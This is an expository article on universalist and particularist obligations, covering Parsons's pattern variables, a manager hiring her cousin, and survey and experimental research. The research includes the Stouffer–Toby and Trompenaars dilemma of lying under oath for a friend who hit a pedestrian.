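# Universalist and Particularist Obligations to Friends, Kin and Strangers

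## Universalist and particularist obligations: the terms and the dispute

Universalism and particularism are two ways of settling what one person owes another. A universalist applies the same rule to everyone, whatever their relation to her, while a particularist lets that relation change what she owes them. Either word can refer to a view someone holds or a habit she follows without thinking. Most people are universalist in some parts of life and particularist in others. The dispute over where each belongs arises in moral philosophy, comparative sociology and the law on matters such as hiring, testimony and bribery.

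A manager has to fill a post, and one applicant is her cousin, who is competent but less experienced than another applicant. She acts as a universalist if she scores every application on the same criteria and appoints whoever comes out on top, and as a particularist if she reasons that he is family and family comes first. Partiality means giving particular people extra weight because of their relationship to the person deciding, while impartiality, in the sense that matters for kin and friends, means giving no one extra weight for that reason.

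The philosopher Bernard Gert defined impartiality relative to a group and a respect. A person is impartial toward a group's members in some respect if which of them gains or loses makes no difference to her conduct in that respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives the example of a professor who has five children and sits on a hiring committee. She is impartial among her children if she cares for them equally, even though she prefers them to other people's children. She is impartial among the candidates if she chooses on merit, which has no place in how she treats her children. Impartiality can also be a mistake. If a father has promised an heirloom to one son several times, then tosses a coin to decide which son gets it, he uses an impartial procedure but wrongs that son. Similarly, if a manager hires by drawing a name from a hat, the procedure is impartial,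 but the best applicant has a fair complaint.

A special obligation is a duty owed to some people but not to everyone, such as a duty to one's child, friend or client. Whether the manager has one to her cousin is debatable, but she certainly has one to her employer, who is her principal, the person or body for whom an agent acts. The other applicants are third parties, meaning that her decision affects them but she does not act for them. The case is therefore more complicated than a conflict between kin and strangers, because part of her reason for judging fairly is itself a special obligation, the one she has to her employer.

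Loyalty is a lasting attachment that leads someone to stand by a person or group even at a cost. Most people count it a virtue, and it is a clear case of partiality. Nepotism is the use of an office or position to benefit relatives, and by extension friends, regardless of merit or entitlement. Appointing the cousin is therefore not nepotism if he comes top on criteria that the manager applied honestly, although outsiders may have trouble telling the difference. If she marks him down to keep up appearances, she is still basing her decision on kinship. She can favour or penalise him because she has discretion, the room that a rule leaves an official to decide a case by judgment. A criterion such as "fits in with the team" leaves far more discretion than a written test does.

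### Parsons's pattern variables

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons gave the two terms their technical meaning. In *Toward a General Theory of Action*, Parsons, Shils and colleagues (1951) argued that a person must make five either-or choices before a situation has a definite meaning for her and she can act in it. They called these choices "pattern variables". The same choices recur in a person's habits, in the expectations of a social role, and in the values of a culture. The manager has two roles at once, and nearly every choice has a different answer in each.

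| Pattern variable | What the role must settle | As manager | As cousin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affectivity or affective neutrality | May she act on her feelings? | She holds them in check | She may show them |
| Self-orientation or collectivity-orientation | May she put private interests before those of a group? | The firm's interest comes first | The family's interest often comes first |
| Universalism or particularism | Does she judge by general standards or by relation to herself? | Same criteria for all applicants | He counts because he is her cousin |
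| Ascription or achievement | Does she respond to what someone is or to what he does? | His record and skills | His birth into the family |
| Specificity or diffuseness | How far does her concern with him extend? | Only to his fitness for the post | To almost any trouble he may have |

Parsons and his colleagues defined universalism in a role as the expectation that decisions about membership and differential treatment will follow completely general standards, regardless of any tie between the person judging and the person judged. Particularism gives priority to that tie. They traced the choice between the two to a difference in how people assess what they encounter. Someone can place another person within a general frame of reference or in relation to himself and his own motives.

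Universalism, on this scheme, is distinct from rewarding merit. A rule that reserves a post for people of noble birth can be universalist, since it applies the same test whoever is judging, even though it ignores achievement. A father who leaves the shop to his hardest-working child rewards achievement but is particularist, because he considers only his own children. Everyday talk of "merit against connections" treats two of the scheme's five choices as one.

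Parsons also addressed the confusion, which still causes trouble, between a rule that applies to everyone and a rule whose content is universalist. The commandment to honor one's father and mother applies to every child, but its content is particularist because each child owes honor to his own parents. A universalist version would require people to honor parents for being parents, no matter whose they were.

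Philosophers also use "particularism" for the thesis that there are no general moral principles, or that good moral judgment does not depend on them. That thesis does not address whether people should favor their kin. Someone who lives by "family first" follows a general principle, so he is a particularist only in the sociologist's sense.

### How universalism became a mark of development

The pattern variables began as a way to describe roles, and Parsons and colleagues were careful about applying them to whole countries. They wrote that calling the American occupational system universalist was shorthand for saying that, compared with other ways of dividing labor, its prevailing norms led people to expect treatment by general standards. It would take much more precise work to establish how often employers departed from those norms.

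Modernization theorists were less cautious. In the two decades after the Second World War, large numbers of American social scientists began to study economic development and political stability in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Many of them described a single path from traditional, particularist society to modern, universalist society.

Parsons (1964) gave an evolutionary version in *Evolutionary Universals in Society*, where he looked for developments that increase a society's ability to cope with its surroundings so much that only societies with them can reach certain higher levels. He compared them to vision, which arose separately in molluscs, insects and vertebrates. He considered four fundamental to modern society: bureaucratic organization, money and markets, a universalistic legal system, and the democratic association with elected leaders. He called the legal system "the most important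 single hallmark of modern society".

Parsons based his argument on history. The Mesopotamian, Chinese and Roman empires developed extensive bureaucracies and markets without a highly general legal order, and then either stopped advancing or became unstable. England industrialized first, and its common law had won independence from royal prerogative and strongly protected property and contract. Parsons thought this type of legal system was a prerequisite for the first industrialization, but one country is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. He allowed that later countries could adopt an innovation without first meeting all the conditions that had produced it.

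The ranking soon met with objections. *Towards a Definition of Modernization* (1966) took Parsons's own pair of terms as its example. It argued that traditional Europe already had a major universalist element in the Christian faith and the Catholic church, and that China had others in Confucianism and the examination system. It described India as extremely particularist because of Hindu religiosity and the caste system. If traditional societies differ this much, a single meaning for "tradition" or "modernity" is useless. Even the placing of India is debatable, because Parsons had listed Hindu law among the important early steps toward a general legal order.

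The objection seriously weakens the claim that a particularist past gave way to a universalist present. It does less to weaken the narrower claim that large economies work better when courts treat litigants alike, which depends on evidence about institutions. The present is also less universalist than the ranking implies. Parsons remarked that no industrial society had come close to doing without kinship. He also thought such societies needed some departures from universalist achievement, namely promotion by seniority and academic tenure, to keep competitive strain bearable. A single label for a country therefore doesn't show which roles people there expect to be universalist.

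### Four questions in the cousin's case

People who argue about the cousin are often answering different questions: what I may do for my friend or relative, what he may expect of me, what the holder of an office may do, and what rules a society should adopt.

The manager can give four different answers without contradicting herself. She may lend her cousin money while he looks for work and spend an evening helping him write to other employers, though she would do neither for a stranger. Helping with his letter to her own firm is a harder case, because she knows about the selection criteria through her office. He may perhaps expect the evening's help and some honest advice, but the loan would be a kindness, and he has no claim to it. As an office-holder, she may not give him extra points, and she may have to hand the decision to a colleague. If asked as a citizen what the law should be, she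 might favor a strict ban on hiring relatives in public agencies while leaving family firms free to hire them.

These answers are consistent because a permission, a claim, a power and a public rule are different. She can be permitted to help him without his having a right to her help, and he can have a right to some help even if the post is not hers to give. She can also believe that the law should leave family firms alone and still think that a particular owner treated a better applicant badly.

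The most common mistake is to use the answer to one question as the answer to another. Someone who defends the appointment by saying that decent people look after their families has answered the question about relatives but not the one about official roles. A critic makes the reverse mistake if he argues that, because officials must be impartial, the manager wrongs every other job-seeker in town by helping her cousin on a Sunday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes common-sense morality as mostly requiring impartiality of people in specific roles, such as judges, umpires, journalists and representatives of public institutions, and perhaps of anyone who is choosing moral rules.

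Separating the questions does not resolve every conflict. If a family believes its members hold good positions for one another's benefit, the cousin may sincerely expect the post, and the manager may agree that he has reason to feel let down, even though her office forbids her to give it to him. But separating the questions does make clear that they disagree about what an office is for, not about whether she cares for him.

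### Impartial decisions and impartial rules

The exception for choosing moral rules is important. In *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, the philosopher Brad Hooker distinguishes three things called impartiality: applying good moral rules impartially, letting impartial benevolence guide each decision directly, and assessing the rules themselves from an impartial standpoint. He observes that if the only good rule were to do whatever one thinks will maximize the total good, applying it impartially might be compatible with direct impartial benevolence. With other rules, a person can be impartial in one of these ways without being impartial in the others.

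Direct impartial benevolence is the most demanding of them. Act consequentialism, in its usual form, requires people to do whatever has the best overall consequences, counting everyone's interests equally. A manager who lived by it would have no special reason to spend her evening helping her cousin, and would look for the job-seeker who stood to gain most from her help. She would not always appoint the best-qualified applicant either, since appointing the one with the most children to support might do more good. The political philosopher Brian Barry complained that this kind of theory requires impartiality in all of life, while common sense requires it only of judges and bureaucrats in their official work.

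To assess a rule impartially, one asks how things would go for everyone, counting each person equally, if people generally lived by it. A rule that parents should take care of their own children does well on this test, because it gives most children someone who knows them and is responsible for them. The rule requires partiality, but it applies to everyone alike. Hooker favors a theory that uses an impartial principle to select rules that leave considerable room for partiality.

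People can also apply such a rule fairly or unfairly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hooker holds that someone fails to apply a rule impartially when partiality at least sometimes guides her in a way that conflicts with following the distinctions pivotal to the rule. A mother who feeds her own child first is following the rule, but an official who excuses an old friend from supporting his children is failing to apply it impartially.

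Two possible rules could apply to the cousin's case. One lets relatives help each other look for work in their own time, which does little harm to outsiders. The other lets managers appoint relatives over better applicants. This harms employers and everyone who relies on the work, and it mainly benefits families that already hold good positions. Both rules give everyone the same permission, though a person whose relatives can't help gains nothing from either. To judge between them, an impartial assessor therefore has to consider how each rule affects people as well as whom it applies to.

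Some philosophers hold that certain kinds of partiality are admirable in themselves and that no impartial principle explains why. On their view, the manager helps her cousin because he is her cousin, and anyone who cites the general benefits of families helping each other misdescribes her reason. Their arguments and the replies to them make up most of the Western debate over special obligations.

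### Shared values and divided verdicts

The subject is puzzling because the two sides have so much in common. Most people find abstract principles of impartiality plausible, and most would also find something badly wrong with a parent who regarded her child as one among millions. Yet people who value both fairness and loyalty give opposite answers when the two conflict, as they do over the manager's shortlist, or in a much-used survey question about a friend who hit a pedestrian while speeding and hopes the respondent will lie to help.

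Two people who disagree about whether a manager should appoint her cousin might differ in how much weight they give to a relative or friend. They might disagree about where official duty begins, so that one treats the job as a public trust and the other as a family's good fortune. They might also expect different things of others. A manager who believes that every other manager in town hires relatives will think her own scruples penalize only her cousin. Any of these reasons could lead someone to appoint him, and an observer could not tell which from the appointment alone. But if managers across the town visibly stopped hiring their relatives, only the person with the third reason would have grounds to change her mind.

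## The friend who hit a pedestrian: what the survey question measures

In the survey question, you are riding in a car driven by a close friend, and he hits a pedestrian. You know he was going at least 35 miles an hour in an area where the limit is 20. There are no other witnesses. His lawyer says that if you testify under oath that he was going only 20, it may save him from serious consequences.

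Respondents then say whether the friend has a definite right, some right or no right to expect their protection. They also say what they think they would do, given their obligations as a sworn witness and as a friend. Their view of the friend's right may not match what they would do, as happened with the manager and her cousin.

### Stouffer and Toby's students

The American sociologists Samuel Stouffer and Jackson Toby wrote the question to study people whose roles conflict. In *Role Conflict and Personality* (1951), they asked whether some people tend to side with their friends across different conflicts while others tend to follow the general rule. Parsons and colleagues reprinted the paper in their book as a pilot study to show that researchers could turn the theory of roles into something measurable.

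In February 1950, 648 undergraduates at Harvard and Radcliffe filled in the questionnaire. Nearly all were taking the same course in social relations, and Stouffer and Toby did not claim that the students represented anyone else. The students read three stories besides the car accident. A New York drama critic dislikes a play in which a close friend has invested all his savings. A doctor examines a friend for an insurance company and has doubts about one or two minor points that are hard to diagnose. Someone who has just left a secret board meeting has dinner with a friend who will be ruined unless he gets out of the market before the board's decision becomes known.

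Stouffer and Toby randomly gave a third of the students versions in which they faced the choice themselves. Another third read versions with the roles reversed, so that the student was driving and a friend had to decide whether to lie for him. The rest read about two men called Smith and Johnson, and predicted what Smith would do if he were an average person. The researchers had expected people to answer differently about themselves and about others, but the three groups had similar distributions on the final scale, with differences no larger than chance would produce. Perhaps the students expected others to behave as they would, or perhaps they answered questions about their own conduct mostly by saying what they thought was normal.

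Stouffer and Toby used Guttman scaling to test whether the stories measured a single tendency. This method orders the stories from the one in which the fewest people side with the friend to the one in which the most do. If a single tendency explains the answers, anyone who sides with the friend in one story should also do so in every later one, so the number of times he sides with the friend is enough to reconstruct his individual answers. For these students, the reconstruction was right about 90 percent of the time. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld also fitted a looser model that allowed for stray answers, and it ranked the students in nearly the same order. Stouffer and Toby sorted the students into five types on this basis, though they thought a rigorous test would need to start with ten or more stories.

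The five types predicted answers to new stories about student life. In one, a student marking examinations for a professor could lift a friend just over the pass mark. 7 percent of the most universalist type sided with the friend, against 49 percent of the most particularist type. In a story about hiding a library book until a friend could collect it, the figures were 16 and 70 percent. In another story, the student was supervising an examination in which a friend was cheating. When Stouffer and Toby added a second, very conscientious supervisor and an even chance of exposure, fewer students sided with the friend. What people say they would do for a friend therefore depends partly on the risk to themselves, and that risk is low in the car story because there are no other witnesses.

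These findings relate questionnaire answers only to other questionnaire answers. Stouffer and Toby said that full confidence in the scale would require comparing it with behavior in a real conflict, and they took seriously a colleague's suggestion that it might reflect differences in imagination. They also pointed out that duties to a friend are emotional and open-ended as well as particularist, while duties to a court are none of these. A student who would lie for his friend might do so more from affection than from any belief that friendship changes what he owes, and the scale does not distinguish between these motives.

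Statisticians have continued to use the data. R Documentation's *Universalistic vs. particularistic values (sample data)*, a help page for the statistical software R, describes a set of 216 respondents and reproduces models that Leo Goodman fitted to their answers. The simplest model treats the four answers as unrelated and has a log-likelihood of −543.6, where a number closer to zero means a better fit. A model with two hidden kinds of respondent fits much better, at −504.5. Adding a third kind raises the figure only to −503.3, a very small improvement for five extra parameters. The answers are therefore related, but these four questions give little reason to prefer a fine gradation of students to two groups.

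### How Trompenaars scored managers

The Dutch management writer Fons Trompenaars asked employees in dozens of countries the question. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner (1997), in *Riding the Waves of Culture*, drew on a database of some 30,000 people, about three-quarters of them managers and the rest administrative staff. They kept the scenarios about the car accident and the insurance doctor, but replaced the drama critic with a journalist reviewing a restaurant in which a friend has invested her savings.

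The scoring follows Stouffer and Toby. Respondents who say the friend has no right to expect help count as universalists, and those who say he has a definite right count as particularists, whatever they say they would do. Those who choose "some right" count as universalists if they say they would refuse to help and as particularists if they say they would help. A country's score is the percentage of its respondents who count as universalists.

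An invented example shows what this does. Suppose that 100 managers at each of two firms answer the question about the car.

| Friend's right to expect help | Would testify to 20 mph? | Counts as | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite | Yes | Particularist | 15 | 28 |
| Definite | No | Particularist | 15 | 2 |
| Some | Yes | Particularist | 10 | 10 |
| Some | No | Universalist | 30 | 10 |
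| None | Yes | Universalist | 2 | 10 |
| None | No | Universalist | 28 | 40 |

Both firms score 60, but 27 managers at Firm A would lie under oath, compared with 48 at Firm B. Fifteen people at Firm A think their friend has every right to expect the lie but would still refuse to tell it, and they count as particularists. Ten people at Firm B would lie for a friend who they think has no right to ask, perhaps out of pity, and they count as universalists. Such combinations may be rare, but a reader can't tell from the score alone how common they are.

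Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner write that two-thirds of respondents in Venezuela would lie to protect their friend. Venezuela's score was 32, so 68 percent gave answers that count as particularist. But some of them may have granted the friend a definite right and still declined to lie. The book's charts show only the combined percentage.

### Three dilemmas and three rankings

Each chart in the 1997 edition covers 31 countries, though not always the same ones. The table gives the scores for eleven of them, and higher scores mean more universalist answers.

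| Country | Car accident | Restaurant review | Insurance doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 97 | 71 | 68 |
| USA | 93 | 66 | 57 |
| Ireland | 92 | 57 | 70 |
| Czech Republic | 83 | 49 | 24 |
| France | 73 | 63 | 54 |
| Japan | 68 | 55 | 64 |
| Indonesia | 57 | 54 | 65 |
| China | 47 | 50 | 57 |
| Russia | 44 | 47 | 29 |
| South Korea | 37 | 45 | 44 |
| Venezuela | 32 | not charted | 39 |

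The accident question produces the ranking most people expect, with Switzerland and the United States at one end and China, South Korea and Venezuela at the other. The American and Chinese scores differ by 46 points for the accident, by 16 for the restaurant, and not at all for the doctor's insurance examination, where both countries score 57. Most of this change comes from the American score, which falls by 36 points between the accident and the examination, while the Chinese score rises by 10.

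The doctor's case differs from the accident in several ways that might explain this. Toning down a doubt about a point that is hard to diagnose is less clearly a lie than swearing to a false speed, and nobody is injured. The party at risk is an insurance company, which some respondents may feel little duty to protect. But the doctor works for that company, so he owes it loyalty as well as honesty. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner suggest that the Japanese and Indonesian respondents answered as they did because they were choosing between loyalty to an organization and loyalty to an individual outside it. They warn that the story may also measure individualism.

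Their account of the Japanese answers, however, is only partly right. They describe the Japanese as jumping to a strongly universalist position on the doctor, but the Japanese score fell from 68 to 64. Japan rose in the ranking because other countries fell further. They similarly describe French and Italian managers as particularist about the accident but strict about the truth where food is concerned. But the French score was ten points lower for the restaurant than for the accident, and Italy does not appear in the accident chart.

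The Czech result is the hardest to fit with the idea that each country has a single level of universalism. Czech respondents scored 83 on the accident story, well above the French and the Japanese, but 24 on the doctor story, lower than every country in that chart except Serbia. Across the 23 countries that appear in both charts, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.5, so a country's score on one story accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in scores on the other. The scores show some common tendency, but a survey with only the doctor story would have produced a quite different ranking of countries.

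The book's explanations depend heavily on which story one looks at. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner connect universalism with Protestantism, in which believers answer to God's written laws without a priest to hear confession and make allowances. But Ireland, a largely Catholic country, matches Sweden at 92 on the accident story and has the highest score on the doctor story. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner also report a strong correlation between universalism and spending per head on pet food, which they attribute to a lack of trust in people, though a simpler explanation is that rich countries spend more on pets.

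### When the pedestrian is badly hurt

The question leaves out how badly the pedestrian was hurt. In their training workshops, Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner noticed that participants wanted to know, and that they drew opposite conclusions from the answer. Some felt a serious injury weakened their duty to the friend because it showed how much the law mattered, while others felt it strengthened the duty because the friend was in worse trouble and needed them more. A British woman in a mostly French group asked about the pedestrian's condition before she would answer. A French participant assumed she shared his view that a death would give the friend an absolute right to support, but she told him that for her it was the opposite.

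Trainers observed this in a classroom. They give no counts, they did not vary the injury systematically, and the participants heard each other's answers while discussing a subject meant to bring out national differences. Their observation is good evidence that both reactions exist, but weak evidence of how common either is in France or Britain. Researchers could easily run a proper test by telling a random half of respondents in each country that the pedestrian was bruised and the other half that he died, then comparing the answers.

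The original question doesn't tell respondents about the injury, so they have to imagine one. If the observation is right, two people who both imagine a death may respond differently, one becoming more willing to protect the friend and the other less. A country's score could then change because people there picture a worse accident, even if they weigh friends against rules in the same way.

### What else could move the scores

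The people in the database worked for multinational and international companies. This makes the national samples more alike in occupation and so easier to compare, but it also makes them a poor guide to whole populations. A manager who joins a foreign multinational in Caracas may be less typical of his country than one who joins a Swiss multinational in Zurich. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner set a minimum of 100 people for each country in which the companies operated. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten points either way for a score near 50. The five-point difference between France and Japan on the accident question therefore means very little, but the gap between the United States and China is far too large to be due to sampling error.

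Translation raises a different problem. The word for "friend" covers only close relationships in some languages and includes acquaintances in others. Stouffer and Toby expected even Harvard students to answer with their own friendships in mind. A respondent who reserves the word for two or three people has a stronger reason to lie than one who uses it for everyone at the office. The idea that a friend has a "right" to expect something may also sound natural in one language and legalistic in another. Trompenaars's team revised the wording to make it clearer across cultures, but respondents could still have friendships of different closeness in mind.

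Respondents also differ in what they expect from the courts. Someone who thinks a judge will hear the case fairly and impose a reasonable penalty can tell the truth without ruining his friend. If he expects the police to demand a bribe, or the court to side with the more influential family, the same testimony could expose his friend to injustice. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner raise this possibility themselves when they ask what happens if a corrupt elite uses the law as a weapon. Laws on false testimony also differ, including in how they treat people who lie to protect a relative.

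A person who distrusts the courts might be willing to lie for anyone, but the question cannot detect this because the driver is always a friend. A man who would help any driver escape a corrupt court is a universalist in that respect, but he scores as a particularist if he says his friend has a definite right to his help. Someone who would never lie under oath scores as a universalist, though he may object to perjury rather than to favoring friends over strangers. To measure partiality, a researcher must compare what people would do for a friend with what they would do for someone else. Surveys in which people split money between a member of their own group and a stranger include that comparison.

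Finally, respondents don't have to testify in court, so they can say they would stand by a friend or tell the truth without having to do either. Managers who fill in the form at their employer's request may also prefer the answer that makes them look suitable for promotion, and companies in different countries may reward different answers.

A study inside a single company avoids some of these difficulties. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner cite research by Zurcher and colleagues on an American bank with branches in Mexico, where the Mexican staff were far more particularist and tended to keep their distance from head office to avoid its universalist pressures. The staff all worked for the same bank, so differences between employers cannot explain the result. But they lived under different courts and police, so differences in trust could still explain it.

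### Hofstede's critique and the 1996 reanalysis

Trompenaars used the three dilemmas to build one of seven dimensions on which he placed national cultures. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social scientist with his own model of national cultures, tested the scheme in *Riding the Waves of Commerce* (1996), using the figures in the first edition of Trompenaars's book. He examined how the country scores varied together and could confirm only two dimensions, one combining individualism with achievement and the other combining universalism with Parsons's contrast between specific and diffuse relationships. Both correlated with Hofstede's own measure of individualism. His more serious complaint was that the questionnaire lacked content validity, meaning its questions did not properly cover what they were supposed to measure.

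Peter Woolliams, a professor of systems management, replied in an appendix to the 1997 edition of Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner. He argued that Hofstede had used answers to single questions, whereas Trompenaars combined several questions into each scale, and that Hofstede had left out the Gulf countries, where dimensions that are correlated elsewhere are not. He reported a reliability of 0.71 for the universalism scale on Cronbach's alpha, which reaches 1 when the answers to a scale's questions agree perfectly. This figure is respectable for a short scale and shows that people answer the questions fairly consistently, but they could do so because every question reflects their feelings about close friends or their opinion of official institutions.

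Woolliams's own figures also partly support Hofstede. The correlation between country scores on universalism and on the specific–diffuse scale was 0.47, among the highest in his table. Stouffer and Toby had already acknowledged that their stories mixed the two. Woolliams is right that a correlation doesn't prove that two scales measure the same thing, but stories that all contain both differences can't separate them.

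Trompenaars also worked with two psychologists to reanalyse answers from 8,841 managers and employees in 43 countries, including large samples from formerly communist ones (Smith, Dugan and Trompenaars 1996, *National culture and the values of organizational employees*). Most of the items concerned universalism, achievement or individualism. The researchers mapped the countries by how similar their average answers were and found three interpretable dimensions. Countries therefore differ systematically on more than Hofstede's two dimensions, though this analysis was not designed to test all seven of Trompenaars's.

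Both analyses compared national averages, while Stouffer and Toby were trying to rank individuals. A pattern among averages is weak evidence about any one person. Even on the car accident question, where the American and Chinese scores are furthest apart, an American and a Chinese respondent picked at random would take the same side about 47 percent of the time.

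## How people judge helping and protecting those close to them

Unlike the car question, experiments let researchers compare judgments about friends and strangers. Researchers keep the act the same and change the relationship between the people involved. They have studied both helping people and shielding them from punishment. These raise different problems, because helping a cousin carry furniture does little harm to anyone else, while hiding his crime wrongs the victim.

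### Helping a cousin or a stranger

In *What We Owe to Family*, McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) asked American online workers to read stories about someone helping and rate how morally good the helper was. In one story, John sees a woman moving into an apartment down the hall and helps her carry in her furniture. The woman is either a stranger or a cousin he hasn't spoken to in years. In some versions, both the stranger and the cousin are moving in and John helps only one of them. Later studies added versions in which one woman is moving in and John stays at home playing video games.

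| Study | Participants | Scale | Helped the only person in need: stranger / relative | Had to choose: helped stranger / helped relative | Ignored the only person in need: stranger / relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 1–7 | 6.27 / 6.07 | 4.91 / 5.35 | not tested |
| 2 | 193 | 1–5 | 4.24 / 4.02 | 3.07 / 3.38 | not tested |
| 3 | 304 | 1–5 | 4.24 / 4.14 | 3.02 / 3.45 | 2.21 / 2.06 |
| 4 | 305 | 1–9 | 7.73 / 7.63 | 5.80 / 6.35 | 4.80 / 4.28 |

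In the first two studies, people thought slightly better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative. But they thought worse of someone who helped a stranger *instead of* a relative. Both results make sense if people regard helping family as a duty. John gets a little less credit for helping his cousin because he owed her the help. If he helps the stranger while his cousin struggles with a sofa, he neglects a duty, and he loses more credit for that than he gains by helping the stranger.

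The ratings allow a rough estimate of how much more harshly people judged neglecting a relative than neglecting a stranger. In Study 1, when only one person needed help, those who helped a stranger were rated 0.20 points higher than those who helped a relative. When both needed help, those who chose the stranger were rated 0.44 points lower than those who chose the relative. Neglecting the relative must therefore have lowered ratings by about 0.64 points more than neglecting the stranger. The same calculation for Study 4, which used a longer scale, also gives 0.64. Study 4 also compared people who helped nobody, and those who ignored a relative were rated 0.52 points lower than those who ignored a stranger, which is reasonably close to the estimate.

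The extra praise for helping strangers is a weaker result than the penalty for passing over a relative. It was small in Studies 1 and 2, with a Cohen's *d* (the difference relative to the spread of the ratings) of 0.17 and 0.25. In the next three studies it appeared reliably only in stories about jobs that require impartiality, though it emerged when McManus and colleagues pooled their results. The penalty appeared in all four studies in the table, with a *d* between 0.35 and 0.46. In Studies 1 and 4, where the scale had a neutral midpoint, people still rated the helper who chose the stranger above that midpoint.

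In Study 4, participants also rated how far the person had fulfilled or violated an obligation, and these ratings fit the duty explanation. But the same people gave both ratings, so a general impression of John could have influenced both. *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by using two groups. One group of 423 Americans said what people in different relationships should do for each other, and another group of 1,320 judged how wrong various acts would be in those relationships. On a scale from −100 to 100, the expectation of care averaged 92 for romantic partners, 25 for housemates and 8 for a boss and employee. The first group's expectations predicted the second group's judgments better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

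People may also penalize John because he looks cold. *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (Hughes, 2017) reported three studies, using both life-or-death and everyday stories, in which participants rated an impartial person as less moral than a partial one, largely because they inferred that the impartial person had less empathy and compassion. A fourth study suggested that people accept a breach of a relationship obligation when it is strongly justified. The two explanations are compatible, since neglecting a duty to one's family may make a person look cold.

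### When the helper has an official role

Debbie, a professor, gets emails from two students who want to talk about graduate school on their only day off. One is a stranger and the other is her cousin's daughter. In stories like this, participants in McManus and colleagues' fifth study thought better of someone who helped the stranger instead of the relative, and thought she had better fulfilled her obligations. Their moral judgment of John had gone the other way. The duty explanation can account for this reversal, because a professor owes something to her students. Coldness can't easily explain it, because ignoring a young relative's email is no warmer than leaving a cousin to carry her own furniture.

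Participants also preferred Debbie to help the stranger when only one student had written. An equal duty to all students doesn't predict this preference. Perhaps they suspected that she would not have driven to a coffee shop on a day off for just anyone, and saw favoritism even though nobody had lost out.

People hold spouses and friends to a different standard from leaders. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Should charity begin at home?* describes a survey of over 2,000 people. Respondents wanted leaders to help whoever needed it most, but were less enthusiastic about a spouse or friend who did the same.

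But an official role doesn't always have this effect. Navarick and Moreno (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals*, asked 431 college students to imagine working in an emergency department after a mass shooting, with the resources to treat only one of two dying patients immediately. The students rated their teenage cousin as more deserving of immediate care than a teenage stranger, and said they were more likely to choose her. When the danger was only a moderate risk of a fall, they no longer rated the cousin as more deserving.

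Navarick and Moreno conclude that a role requiring impartiality can't be relied on to suppress bias when the stakes are high. The fall result supports this, but their study also differs from the professor's case in that the students were deciding about their own cousin, while Debbie's judges were assessing someone else's favoritism. People may well demand that other officials be impartial even if they wouldn't manage it themselves.

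### Shielding someone from the police

In *Punish or Protect?*, Weidman, Sowden and colleagues (2020) ran ten studies with 2,847 participants on dilemmas such as whether to tell a police officer that you saw a friend steal a smartphone. People expected to protect those close to them more than distant acquaintances, and to discipline those close to them privately. The difference shrank when participants thought about themselves in the third person, as an observer might.

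According to *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others*, by Baldwin, Berg and colleagues, researchers had run more than 25 such experiments by 2024, with nearly 9,000 participants, all in the United States. The effect was largest for severe offenses, with a *d* of 0.9. If the answers follow a bell curve, this means about four in five people asked about someone close were more protective than the average person asked about someone distant.

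Closeness matters more when the crime is worse. This may be because people turn against a distant acquaintance faster than against a friend as the crime gets worse. The wider gap does not show that they become more willing to protect the friend.

These findings concern what people say they *would* do. Soter, Berg and colleagues (2021), in *What we would (but shouldn't) do for those we love*, also asked what they morally *should* do. Participants thought they should protect close offenders more than distant ones, but said they would protect a close offender considerably more than they should.

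The obvious explanation is that affection or fear of losing a friend overcomes people's principles. Another is that people take "should" to mean duty, not permission. If a woman believes that she may lie for her brother but doesn't have to, she isn't admitting any fault when she says she would. But the difference between duty and permission can't be the whole explanation. In an experiment by Kurzban and colleagues that Navarick and Moreno describe, people thought sacrificing one person to save five was equally wrong whether all six were their own brothers or strangers, but they were more willing to do it when the six were brothers.

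Participants' answers about what they "would" do are also only predictions. Matthew Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that *Punish or Protect?* raises the possibility that participants underestimated their willingness to lie to the police. If they did, the gap between what people do and what they think they should do is wider than their answers suggest.

### Punishing a friend privately

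People who keep a friend's crime from the police may still punish him themselves. *The Relational Nature of Punishment* (Tepe and Faber, 2026) reports five preregistered experiments, with 2,170 participants, on how people respond when someone wrongs a third person. When the offender was close to them, participants wanted less punishment from the authorities, but they imposed more punishment of their own and were more likely to confront him. They also felt emotions that involved blaming both him and themselves. These effects grew stronger with closeness and held across offenses of varying severity.

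People can also protect a relative without thinking any better of what he did. In *Does it matter who harmed whom?* (McKee, Kim and colleagues, 2023), about 6,350 people in Brazil, China, Korea, Romania, Britain and the United States rated harmful acts on a 100-point scale of wrongness. Participants who felt equally close to offender and victim rated insulting or humiliating a stranger about 5 points worse when a family member did it than when another stranger did, although the researchers had expected them to go easier on relatives. For physical harm, the difference was about 2 points. The model estimates overall severity separately for each country but only one effect of family ties for all six, so it can't show whether the extra harshness toward relatives is greater in Korea than in Britain.

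The car question doesn't measure whether people would punish a friend privately. A man who would lie in court and then make his friend pay the pedestrian's medical bills gives the same answer as one who would lie and never mention the accident again. Private punishment may not comfort victims much, since they have no say in it and may never hear of it.

### What changes across cultures

In 1992, the psychologists Joan Miller and David Bersoff compared how Indians and Americans judged conflicts between a duty to a friend and a rule of justice. In one story, a man who has lost his money can get to his best friend's wedding with the rings only by stealing a stranger's train ticket. Indians put the duty to the friend first more often than Americans did. Many psychologists have since expected people in collectivist societies, where group ties count for more, to protect their friends more than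 Americans do.

Baldwin and colleagues found the opposite in Japan. They asked 361 Americans and 336 Japanese to name someone close or distant and imagine a police officer asking about a crime that person had committed. On a six-point scale of willingness to protect the offender, Americans averaged 4.51 for someone close and 3.45 for someone distant, while the Japanese averaged 3.56 and 3.15. Closeness increased willingness to protect the offender in both countries, but less than half as much in Japan. This is hard to reconcile with the car question, on which Japanese managers scored well below Americans for universalism. But the samples were very different, and the managers' score depended partly on what they thought a friend had a right to expect.

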